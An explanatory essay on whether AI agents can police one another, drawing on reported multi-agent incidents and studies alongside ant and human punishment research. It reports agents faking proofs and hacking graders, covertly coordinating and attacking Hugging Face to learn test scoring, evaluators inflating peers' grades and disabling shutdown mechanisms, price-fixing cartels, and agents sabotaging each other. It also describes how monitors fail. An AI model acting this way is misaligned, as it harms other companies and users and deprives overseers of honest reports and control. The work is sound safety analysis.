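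Stopping agents from communicating would close the shared channels that spread the method, but the objectors learned of the fraud through those same channels. Agents without channels may also build their own, as OpenAI's agents did when they found a way to post on an obscure German wiki. DeepMind's researchers therefore prefer to give agents open channels that both people and other agents can audit.

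### Ostrom's graduated sanctions

The researchers also argue that repairing the grader would not be enough, because agents would keep searching for the next flaw. They draw instead on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without selling them off or handing them to the state. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, she identified features common to long-lasting arrangements. Users or people accountable to them monitored the resource, most of those affected could take part in changing the rules, and there were cheap ways to settle disputes. Sanctions were graduated, with small penalties for first or minor offences and larger ones for repeated or serious offences.

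DeepMind's researchers treat the swarm's library as a shared resource of this kind. False proofs spoil it for everyone who hopes to learn from it. Clark quotes them recommending "graduated sanctioning and conflict-resolution" through tools that the platform would give all its agents.

Graduated sanctions suit enforcers that make mistakes. At the rates METR measured for reward hacking, an auditor would wrongly flag 5% of honest work and catch 87% of cheating. If one flag means expulsion, an honest agent has a 40% chance of being expelled within ten tasks. If expulsion takes three flags, that chance falls to about 1%, while an agent that cheats on all ten tasks is still almost certain to be expelled. This assumes that the auditor's mistakes are independent, which they may not be if an honest agent works in an unusual way.

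The weakness of this approach is that it is slow. If the 14 cheats shared the 34 problems equally, each took only two or three, so a rule that expelled agents after a third offence would hardly have taken effect before the problems ran out. In a swarm, penalties that start small probably need to be paired with the power to cancel a violation's result at once, so that a false proof earns nothing and the problem reopens. Cancelling a result also does less harm than expulsion if the accusation turns out to be wrong.

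Graduated penalties also depend on a record of who has offended before. DeepMind's agents had lasting names, but the agents in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game got new labels every round, so a repeat offender would have looked like a first-time one.

### Why the whistleblowers objected

The whistleblowers acted on a rule that none of their peers was enforcing. They had no reward for reporting and no penalty for staying silent, and they could see that cheating worked. This counts against the idea that policing can replace values, because their willingness to police seems to have come from something like a value, perhaps a commitment to honest mathematics or a trained habit of following instructions. Tools for disputing and removing proofs would have let these agents enforce the rule, but would not have given them a reason to do so.

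Self-interest may explain part of their behaviour. An honest agent would gain if the organisers took credit away from the cheats and reopened the problems, much as a contributor gains when a free-rider starts to contribute. Prover-phi also guessed that the open problems were a test of whether agents would cheat, and an agent that believes people are watching has reason to behave well. Neither motive easily explains prover-rho's behaviour, since it left the experiment after reporting the flaw and so gave up any chance at a reopened problem.

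Shared training did not produce shared conduct either. All 100 agents had the same weights and the same ban on cheating, although the researchers had given each a different mathematical persona. Nine cheated, and five more followed after seeing that the first nine went unpunished. The values that motivated the whistleblowers were too unevenly shared, or too easily overridden, to protect the library without enforcement.

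Instructions can restrain agents much better when combined with other safeguards. In *How to control an agent swarm*, Krishnan (2026) discusses the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face while running without many of the usual protections. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software made break-ins outside the assigned task more than 100 times less likely. Krishnan points out that this does not show whether the agents still wanted to break in.

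The same uncertainty applies to the whistleblowers. Researchers could reduce it by repeating the DeepMind experiment with tools that let agents remove false proofs, but only at some disadvantage to themselves and with no chance of winning the reopened problems. Agents that still removed the proofs would be enforcing the rule for its own sake. If agents stopped policing, the original protests were probably driven more by competition for problems than by concern for the rule.

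## Collusion between enforcers and offenders

An agent that catches another breaking a rule can object, as the DeepMind whistleblowers did. It can also keep quiet in exchange for a share of the gains, or join in. Which option benefits the agent most depends largely on how likely someone else is to expose the offence.

### When silence pays

Suppose an agent discovers a scheme to cheat its operator. Reporting the scheme earns 2 tokens. If the scheme succeeds, an agent that joined gains 8 tokens and one that kept quiet gains 4. If someone else exposes it, an agent that joined loses 16 and one that kept quiet loses 2. If the chance of exposure is p, joining yields 8 − 24p tokens on average and keeping quiet yields 4 − 6p. Joining is therefore best when p is below about 22%, keeping quiet between 22% and 33%, and reporting above that.

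The table assumes that every other agent that knows of the scheme has a 5% chance of reporting it and decides independently.

| Other agents that know | Chance that at least one reports | Value of joining | Value of keeping quiet | Value of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5.7 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 7 | 30% | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 14 | 51% | −4.3 | 0.9 | 2 |

A larger group makes collusion riskier here, but the effect is fragile. If the 14 others will all make the same decision, the chance of exposure stays at 5% and joining is worth 6.8. Silence can also encourage more silence. An agent that sees 14 others say nothing may conclude that each has only a 1% chance of reporting. Joining is then worth 4.8 and is again the best choice.

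### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the communication back to training runs in May. An agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in a shared software store asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an approved tool and believes they extended the habit to settings where they had no such tool. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. OpenAI wiped the message board in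 early July while repairing the store, but the people in charge of the repair did not understand what the board was, and agents soon built another. Clark reports a separate case in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a German message board.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task could not pass by working honestly. It also lost nothing when another agent cheated, because each had its own task and score. In the DeepMind swarm, by contrast, every false proof closed a problem that an honest agent might have solved. This difference in incentives may help explain why many agents protested in the DeepMind swarm but few did here.

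Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some used their peers' conduct as a reason to carry on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a peer posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it.

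Peer influence was probably not the main motive. When METR had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, they found that 97 wanted access to the scoring system or information about it, 25 were following another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. The categories overlap, and METR did not have time to check them carefully. Anderson also argues, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuading. However, in simulations of how opinions spread, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) found in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* that conformity can drive individually aligned agents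 into a stable misaligned state.

The agents on the board also had much of what mutual policing requires. They kept the same names, and some signed their messages to prevent impersonation. They could veto a plan or ask one another to hold off, though not everyone complied. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and others pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises. METR noticed no free-riding. The agents used most of this discipline for a project that OpenAI had not authorised and that harmed another company.

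A few agents did apply ethical limits. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first complied. Some declined to take part in the attack at all, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling it "clearly unethical."

Anderson wrote in August 2026 that there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the swarm. METR's findings support the claim about reporting. Its search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting people, but none that tried. Some thought reporting was not their task or saw no way to do it. Others posted their concerns on the message board instead, including one that called for urgent containment after finding an exposed private key.

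It is less clear whether any agent tried to stop the swarm. OpenAI says that some took destructive action to prevent the transfer of private data, but the message it quotes as an example shows only a refusal to take part. At most, a few agents resisted particular acts while the attack continued.

If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1 in 200 chance of alerting people, the chance that none would do so would have been about 1 in 400. Either each agent's chance was much smaller than 1 in 200, or the agents kept silent for shared reasons, such as the lack of an obvious place to report. Developers can provide a reporting channel more easily than they can change an agent's motives, though an agent that gains from the cheating might still not use it.

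OpenAI had not run its usual monitors of agents' written reasoning on these tests. It says that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This suggests that the agents' reasoning contained plenty of evidence for an enforcer willing to act on it. Because OpenAI has the benefit of hindsight, its claim does not show how well the system would catch an unfamiliar kind of attack.

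### Evaluators that protect a peer

The Hugging Face agents stood to gain from one another's cheating. Yujin Potter and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether an AI evaluator would protect another AI without that incentive. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown if done properly. Fortune (2026) reported that all seven showed protective behaviour, which the researchers call peer preservation.

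In one task, the evaluator scored 20 pieces of a peer's work that the researchers had designed to fail. The evaluator had information that a low score would lead to the peer's removal. In another task, it graded a peer on a year of financial results that showed steady losses. Company guidelines required the lowest grade, which triggered a shutdown. Evaluators sometimes inflated the score or grade. In other tasks, models switched off the shutdown mechanism, moved a peer's files to safety against instructions, or followed the rules only when told that someone was watching.

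*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong, repeated the main tests on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and type of peer. Evaluators again favoured their peers, more so when records showed that the two had worked well together. How often they misreport is much less certain, so no single rate would mean much. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini with the same set-up.

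In the replication, four models protected a human employee who would be fired for a low score about as much as they had protected an AI peer. This looks more like reluctance to seriously harm a colleague than loyalty to other AIs. Some Claude models openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical, which obstructs enforcement but does not deceive anyone.

Critics also suspect that the models recognised the tests as artificial. anintent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* quotes Potter as writing, "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation." Researchers at Google DeepMind had found that models rarely sabotaged their own shutdown unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal. That seems not to explain the Berkeley results, because Dawn Song, another of the Berkeley researchers, told Fortune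 (2026) that her team's prompts contained no such language.

The remedy for an evaluator that passes failing work depends on its reason for doing so. If it is reluctant to cause a shutdown, an operator could avoid telling it what a low score leads to, or make the first penalty milder. Not showing the evaluator its history with the peer might also help, since that history can give it a reason to shield a trusted partner. But in mutual policing, agents need a record of past dealings to recognise repeat offenders.

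### Prices without a price war

Anthropic tested for collusion in a market where Claude agents tried to maximise their own profits. In each run, three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it. In this kind of market, known as a Bertrand game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so each seller has reason to undercut the others until the price falls almost to cost.

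When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one pointed out that they all paid 10 and that a price war would destroy everyone's margin. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

A cartel has to keep its own members from undercutting one another. Suppose three sellers, each with a unit cost of 10, share 100 customers at a price of 20. Each makes a profit of about 333 a round. A seller that charges a cent less makes almost 1,000 once, but the others can respond by cutting their prices to cost, which leaves everyone with no profit in later rounds. Undercutting therefore pays only if the market will last no more than about three rounds. With eight sellers, each makes 125 a round, so staying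 in the cartel pays only if the market will last more than eight rounds. Larger cartels should be harder to sustain, although a public price list helps them by exposing every defection immediately.

The evidence for collusion is strongest in the runs with a private channel, because the agents wrote down their agreement. Equal prices do not prove collusion, since fierce competition also drives sellers to the same price. The relevant measure is how far the price stays above cost, and Anthropic gives no figures for this in the runs without direct messages. The agents also had no instruction to protect customers, so the experiment shows what profit-seeking agents may do when nobody represents the public. It does not test whether they would break an explicit rule against price-fixing.

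### Correctable alone but not together

A group can escape human control even if none of its members would do so alone. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) analyses agents that can act immediately, wait for a person's approval or switch themselves off. It calls an agent corrigible if waiting is at least as good for it as the other two options. An agent that is unsure whether its action would do good or harm has reason to wait, because a person can block a harmful action. But people make mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough would rather not wait.

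If the agent's beliefs about the value of its action follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits when

|μ| ≤ σ²/2β

where β measures how error-prone the person is. With σ at 2 and β at 1, the limit is 2, so an agent that expects its action to be worth 1 waits.

If a second agent has the same beliefs about its own action, and the values of the two actions add up, neither agent's choice affects the value of the other's action. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case, two agents that would each wait alone also wait together. This fails in several cases where the actions interact. For example, if there is a bonus of 2 when both act and each agent expects the other to act, each expects its own action to add 3. That is above the limit, so both act without asking.

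Rivalry can have a similar effect. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two nations whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables.

| | Other system acts | Other system waits |
|---|---|---|
| This system acts | 3 | 4 |
| This system waits | 2 | 6 |

The figures are payoffs to one system, and the other faces the same choice. Both do best if both wait. But if each expects the other to act, neither has a reason to wait, because acting gets it 3 and waiting only 2. On these invented figures, a system should wait unless it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. The danger of both acting is therefore greatest where agents already distrust one another, and testing each agent on its own would not reveal it.

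### Copies that choose alike

Two copies of one model might escape this trap by reasoning that they will make the same choice, since each gets 6 if both wait and only 3 if both act. Anthropic has found that copies often make the same choice, but it has not found that they choose well. Besides the agents that chose the same name for their code, several agents in separate runs of a writing workshop gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program.

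In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards. In another experiment, agents sharing a limited computing system all tried to push their jobs through by repeatedly submitting requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Copies that make the same choices do not necessarily share an interest. They have little reason to report one another when their operators give them the same goal, or when one can benefit from another's success, as on the OpenAI message board. Opposed goals, such as those of a buyer's agent and a seller's, give copies a reason to expose each other's cheating but do not improve their judgment. Because the copies had the same training, one may overlook a trick for the same reason that the other thinks it acceptable.

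Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. The split among DeepMind's agents showed that even identical models do not always act alike.

A calculation shows how much it could help to vary the monitors. Suppose an operator uses three monitors, each of which catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of innocent acts. The operator can act on a single flag or require two monitors to agree.

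| The three monitors | Violations caught, one flag enough | Innocent acts flagged, one flag enough | Violations caught, two flags needed | Innocent acts flagged, two flags needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that always agree | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| Different models with unrelated mistakes | 99% | 14% | 90% | 0.7% |
| Different models that share half of their misses | 90% | 14% | 87% | 0.7% |

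Varied monitors catch far more violations than copies do if one flag is enough, but they also accuse nearly three times as many innocent agents. When two flags are required, the varied group catches more violations than the copies and accuses fewer innocent agents. In the last row, all three monitors overlook the same 10% of violations, so adding more monitors with that blind spot could not raise the share caught above 90%.

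### Monitors from different families

Anderson argues that a monitor should always be a different model from the agent it watches, and preferably from a different family, meaning a line of models that a developer builds and trains separately. Whatever leads one agent astray, such as a persuasive message or a feature of a shared workplace, may affect every copy that meets it. A monitor that the same message can persuade is likely to fail when the operator needs it most. Using a different model is already common, but using a different family is less so.

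The argument is plausible, but Anderson gives no measurements of how often different model families make the same mistakes, and the results in the table depend on that rate. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, often with similar methods, so different families may share many blind spots.

Different model families can also share a tendency to collude. The replication found peer preservation in models from five developers. Anderson also describes AISI tests in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated with other agents across runs. They did so without permission, as OpenAI's agents had, but less seriously. A monitor from a rival company may therefore be less likely to repeat an agent's mistake but just as reluctant to give the agent a failing score.

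Training can also make a monitor less useful. If developers penalise agents when a monitor catches them cheating, but undetected cheating still earns a high reward, the agents may learn to cheat in ways that the monitor misses, or to collude with it. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some monitors out of training and using them only to check the result. Those monitors would still need to have no stake in the cheating and a way to alert someone who can stop the agents.

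## Sanctions used against rivals and rule-followers

Enforcers that collude leave offenders unpunished. Enforcers can also punish agents that have broken no rule, because a sanction strong enough to stop a cheat can stop a competitor too. In one ant from Brazil, for example, enforcement can be hard to tell from self-defence.

### The marked challenger

The ant *Dinoponera quadriceps* has no queen caste. Every female is a worker that could mate and breed, but in an average colony of about 80 only one does. She heads a small group of high-ranking workers, who do little work and may replace her if she dies.

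Sometimes one of them challenges her first. The breeder may then rub her sting against the challenger without piercing her, which leaves a smear from the Dufour's gland. Low-ranking workers often respond by seizing the challenger and taking turns holding her still for up to three or four days. She usually loses her rank and her chance to breed, and occasionally the workers kill her.

Monnin, Ratnieks and Jones (2002), in *Pretender punishment induced by chemical signalling in a queenless ant*, tested whether the smear itself triggers the attack. They applied gland contents from breeders and from other workers to second-ranked ants, always using glands from a different colony. The ants lost their high rank in 4 of 9 trials with a breeder's gland and in 2 of 27 with another worker's (p = 0.02, one-sided test). The numbers are small, but workers also held the ants more often and for longer after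 the breeder's gland was applied. The breeder in the nest had not marked these ants, so the workers were responding to a false signal.

### Police or bodyguards

Relatedness explains why the workers help. The breeder mates once and is usually their mother, so a low-ranking worker's average relatedness is 0.5 to her mother's offspring but only 0.375 to a sister's. If a sister takes over, fewer of the worker's genes are passed on. The new breeder also takes about six weeks to become fully fertile. The old breeder would lose even more from a takeover, since her relatedness is 0.5 to her own offspring and 0.25 to a daughter's. The attack therefore defends the breeder's position and also benefits the workers who carry it out.

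The challenger's motive is less obvious, because she is as closely related to her mother's offspring as to her own. She gains by taking over before another high-ranking sister does.

The interests of breeder and workers could still diverge. An ageing breeder may produce fewer young than a replacement would. If we ignore any losses from the changeover, the workers' genes do better under a new breeder once the old one's output falls below 75% of her replacement's (0.375/0.5). The old breeder's own genes do better if she stays until it falls below 50% (0.25/0.5). Between 50% and 75%, she would gain by marking a challenger, but the workers would do better to leave the challenger alone. An experiment with failing breeders could show whether workers then ignore the mark. If they do, that would be good evidence that they don't simply protect her.

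Workers can ignore the mark, which may also discourage forgery. Monnin and colleagues suggest that if high-ranking ants faked it, breeders would change so often that natural selection would favour workers that stopped responding. Alternatively, only a fully fertile ant may be able to make the mark.

Forgery does succeed in some other ants. Queens of *Leptothorax gredleri* take over foreign nests by smearing the resident queen with a secretion that makes her own workers attack her. Those workers are worse off for responding, whereas the *Dinoponera* workers normally benefit.

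### Punishing the generous

People also punish those who have done nothing wrong. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a public goods game with and without punishment. The students played by the rules that Teo later used with language models, and never learned who had punished them. The researchers called punishment antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

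Antisocial punishment occurred in every city, but the amount varied widely. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, while in some other cities players punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. Punishment of free-riders varied much less. The table gives average contributions for six of the cities.

| City | Without punishment, out of 20 | With punishment, out of 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
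| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

Among the 16 cities, those with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no statistically significant difference in the other five.

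Punishing contributors can remove the incentive to contribute. A player gains 0.6 tokens by keeping a token instead of contributing it, so keeping all 20 gains 12. If free-riders lose 15 tokens to punishment and contributors lose none, contributing is better by 3. If contributors also lose 6, free-riding is better by 3, even though free-riders lose more than twice as much to punishment.

Revenge was probably one motive. Players who were punished in one round tended to punish antisocially in the next, perhaps because they suspected the high contributors. But a player who wants to finish ahead has a reason to punish anyone, because spending one token to take three from the target improves the punisher's relative position by two, whatever the target did. Some of the language models Teo tested also punished high contributors more, without any sign of revenge.

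Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. They conclude that peer punishment works alongside formal law but is a poor replacement for it. The evidence is a correlation among students from 16 cities, and antisocial punishment also varied with other features of their societies, so the cause is uncertain. If the conclusion holds for AI agents, mutual policing would work poorly in open environments, which need it most because they lack a reliable authority.

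### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic created a conflict in which every agent was following its instructions. Three copies of a Claude model had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, but one was told to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. At first, none knew that the others existed. Each had enough control over the machine to remove the others' access. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched each for four hours.

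Agents running on every model soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out, sabotaged one another's work and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Each agent treated the others as offenders for obeying their own users, although none had broken a rule.

One agent, running on Mythos Preview, considered revoking the other agents' access and called the idea "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. Like the breeder's mark, the sanction would have ended a damaging conflict and left the agent that imposed it in charge.

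Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent shut the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models tested, either ended this way or never settled.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a resolution. This happened in 98% of runs with Mythos 5, which leaves only two or three of its 120 runs for the other outcomes combined.
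- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going when time ran out, as it was in dozens of runs with the two oldest models.

In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly".

### Why better models did not simply behave better

The count of truces makes the strongest models look gentler than they were. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and made peace. Anthropic classed these runs as truces. Greater technical skill lets an agent use force sooner and more effectively, but doesn't make it more willing to hold back. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a LessWrong post, points out that Sonnet 5 made the second most truces, ahead of Opus 4.8 and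 Mythos Preview.

Anthropic suspects that the two oldest models did worst because they failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. An agent that recognises that another agent has conflicting orders has a reason to stop fighting it, but can also use that knowledge to get its way by other means.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to build a version in each language and keep the one that performed best in tests. In one run, the Rust agent proposed this after working out that Rust would probably win. It called the plan "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to look as if it were choosing the measure to suit itself. The other two agents accepted defeat and abandoned their instructions, though a test of how easily the users' own staff could maintain the program might have produced a different winner.

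*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog commentary, objects that this truce left two of the three users without what they had asked for. It argues that the agents had no authority to give up their users' goals and that a person should have decided which language to use.

According to the commentary, the percentages also should not be treated as rates of conflict in ordinary use. The researchers chose the incompatible tasks, gave the agents unusually broad powers and tested only Claude models. Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the design, but the experiment mainly shows how such conflicts develop once they start.

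Training could make agents more or less inclined to fight. Anderson describes a simulated business competition in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. An agent that has learned to defend itself may therefore need separate training to recognise when nobody is attacking it.

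### Keeping punishment from becoming a weapon

Agents that police one another need enough power to stop violations. The honest agents in DeepMind's mathematics experiment could not remove even one false proof, while each agent in Anthropic's experiment could shut out two colleagues. Four safeguards could make such power harder to abuse: agreed rules, proportionate penalties, a right of appeal and limits on who may punish. Researchers have tested forms of the first and last with AI agents, but mainly to see whether they improve cooperation, not whether they prevent abuse.

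Agreed rules give agents a way to distinguish an offence from an inconvenience. A rule that assigned the program to one language before work began would have prevented the conflict. In the fishing experiment by Gupta and colleagues, groups that voted on a rule lasted longer, but that does not show whether voting protected agents that followed the rule from punishment. The performance contest shows that agreement is not enough if one side chooses the rule after working out who will win. It is safer to settle the rule before anyone knows whom it will favour, and to involve the people whose interests are at stake in the decision, because a group can agree on rules that harm outsiders, as the members of a price-fixing cartel do.

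Keeping sanctions proportionate limits the damage that a mistaken or malicious one can do. Weakening them is one way to do this, but it makes honest enforcement more expensive. In the original four-player game, each sanction costs the enforcer 1 token and takes 3 from its target, so two sanctions deter a free-rider who stands to gain 5 tokens. If each sanction took only 1 token, a player could no longer get ahead of a rival by punishing it, but deterring the free-rider would take six sanctions and cost the enforcers 6 tokens instead of 2.

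Matching the sanction to the offence avoids some of this trade-off. Reversing a disputed change to a program, for example, does far less harm than locking out the agent that made it. Graduated sanctions apply the same idea to repeat offenders by increasing the penalty as offences recur. Games like the one Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used fix what the punisher gives up and how much each sanction affects its target, so they cannot show whether graduated penalties would work better among AI agents.

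An appeal lets someone other than the accuser correct a wrongful punishment, and it can make false accusations unprofitable. Suppose an agent gains 10 tokens if a rival is expelled, and appeals overturn 80% of false charges. A false charge is then worth 2 tokens on average, so a fine of more than 2.5 tokens for each rejected charge would remove the incentive. However, an honest accuser whose charges fail 20% of the time would lose more than 0.5 tokens per charge on average. That accuser might stop reporting unless the system paid for successful reports.

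Anthropic observes that agents have "no court to appeal to". The closest thing to a court in its experiments was an arbiter in a search for software flaws. Forty-five agents reviewed one another's findings, and the arbiter, a separate agent, decided which were new and valid. This did not test appeals, because the arbiter judged findings rather than accusations, and Anthropic did not compare the results with those of a similar group that had no arbiter.

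Limits on who may sanction have been tested most directly, in the public goods game where only a manager could punish. Contributions rose in some groups, but the manager could abuse this power, and the game included no comparison with punishment by peers. A title alone seems to have little effect. When Anthropic named one agent chief executive of a group building a computer game, the results hardly changed. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* attributes this to the agent's lack of authority, since it could not cancel work or control a budget.

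ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, responded to the experiment in *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*. Like the commentary, the response recommends giving each agent only the access its task requires. This would prevent many lockouts, but agents with no power over one another cannot police one another.

*Dinoponera* suggests a compromise in which one party accuses and others decide whether to act. This protects the innocent only if those others have different interests from the accuser and can refuse. Copies of the accuser might just agree with it. Anthropic's experiment would be a good place to try this. Each agent could freeze a disputed change, but only a separate agent or a person could remove anyone's access. Researchers could then count how often agents still harmed one another and how often all three users got a say in the result.

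## Who enforces the duty to enforce

An agent that never punishes cannot abuse its power to punish. Never punishing is also the easiest choice, because the agent that imposes a sanction bears the burden while everyone who follows the rules benefits. Second-order free-riding of this kind can undo mutual policing even if no enforcer colludes with an offender or attacks a rival.

### How enforcement decays

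In the four-player game, the two players who punish a free-rider end the round with 14 tokens each, while the contributor who doesn't punish ends with 15. If the free-rider then starts to contribute, all three gain the same 5 tokens in each later round, so the two punishers stay one token behind.

If operators copy agents in proportion to what they earn and a violation occurs every round, the ratio of enforcers to second-order free-riders falls by a fifteenth each round, so it halves about every ten rounds. A population that starts with nine enforcers for every second-order free-rider has equal numbers of each after about 32 rounds.

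Second-order free-riders follow the rule but don't punish agents who break it. As their numbers grow, groups with only one willing enforcer become common. Agents in these groups gain by breaking the rule, because it takes two sanctions to outweigh the benefit.

### Punishing those who do not punish

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in 1986 with 20 agents. An agent could defect to gain 3 points, which took 1 point from each of the others. Any agent that saw the defection could give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector. Successful agents left more copies of themselves, with occasional random changes. Axelrod concluded that the norm against defecting would usually collapse, because agents lost points by punishing.

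Axelrod then added a metanorm, a rule that agents must also punish anyone who sees a defection and lets it pass. An agent loses 2 points by punishing a defector but risks losing 9 by doing nothing, so punishing is the better choice if the chance of that penalty is more than about 22%. Axelrod found that metanorms could prevent defection if the initial conditions were favourable enough.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it for much longer. Over the long term, the initial conditions made no difference, and metanorms failed to prevent defection most of the time with Axelrod's figures. Small changes to the figures or to arbitrary details of the model could also reverse his results.

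Under the metanorm, punishing a bystander also lowers the punisher's payoff by 2, and nobody punishes an agent for failing to do it. Axelrod's model makes this gap matter less than it should by assuming that a single number sets each agent's readiness to punish both defectors and bystanders, so no agent can give up one kind of punishment and keep the other. An AI agent with written rules could delete the rule about bystanders and keep the one about defectors.

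### When offenders are rare

*The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) bases a different answer on an asymmetry between the two kinds of free-riding. The four-player game has the same asymmetry. A free-rider ends a round with 10 tokens more than a contributor, however few free-riders there are, but an enforcer's disadvantage against a second-order free-rider depends on how often it has to punish. If violations occur in one round in ten, enforcers average 19.4 tokens a round and second-order free-riders 19.5. The ratio of enforcers to second-order free-riders then takes about 135 rounds to halve, instead of ten.

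Competition between groups can outweigh the small disadvantage that enforcers have against second-order free-riders within every group. Groups that keep their enforcers earn nearly 20 tokens a member, while groups that lose them fall towards 10, so enforcement can spread if failing groups die out or copy successful ones. This requires groups to stay fairly separate. Agents that deal with anyone on the public internet may not belong to any group whose success depends on its own enforcers.

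Experiments with people support parts of this account. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found that players were more willing to punish free-riders when their group was competing with another, but no more willing to punish cooperators. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2025) describes a contribution game played by successive generations of participants, in which the price of punishing varied. At 1 cent, contributions stayed high. At 2 cents, they fell and then recovered after three or four generations. At 5 cents, they had fallen to a relatively low level after nine generations.

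People can also make enforcement less of a burden by acting together. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010), observe that people often punish free-riders as a group when this is an efficient way to sustain cooperation. In the four-player game, a lone enforcer wastes its token because a single sanction does not deter. An enforcer that acts only with a partner avoids this waste, so it loses less while enforcers are few.

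### Selection among AI agents

All these models assume that successful behaviour spreads. Among AI agents, this can happen without breeding, because companies copy the instructions and settings of agents that do well and abandon the rest. Hendrycks argues that natural selection needs only variation, some inheritance of traits, and differences in how well the variants spread. He expects it to favour agents with weaker constraints, since an agent told not to get *caught* breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it.

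Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced such selection on a small scale in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

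One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other charged 1 unit for each token an agent wrote. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The average fell to 160 tokens, and one of the surviving prompts began, "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less.

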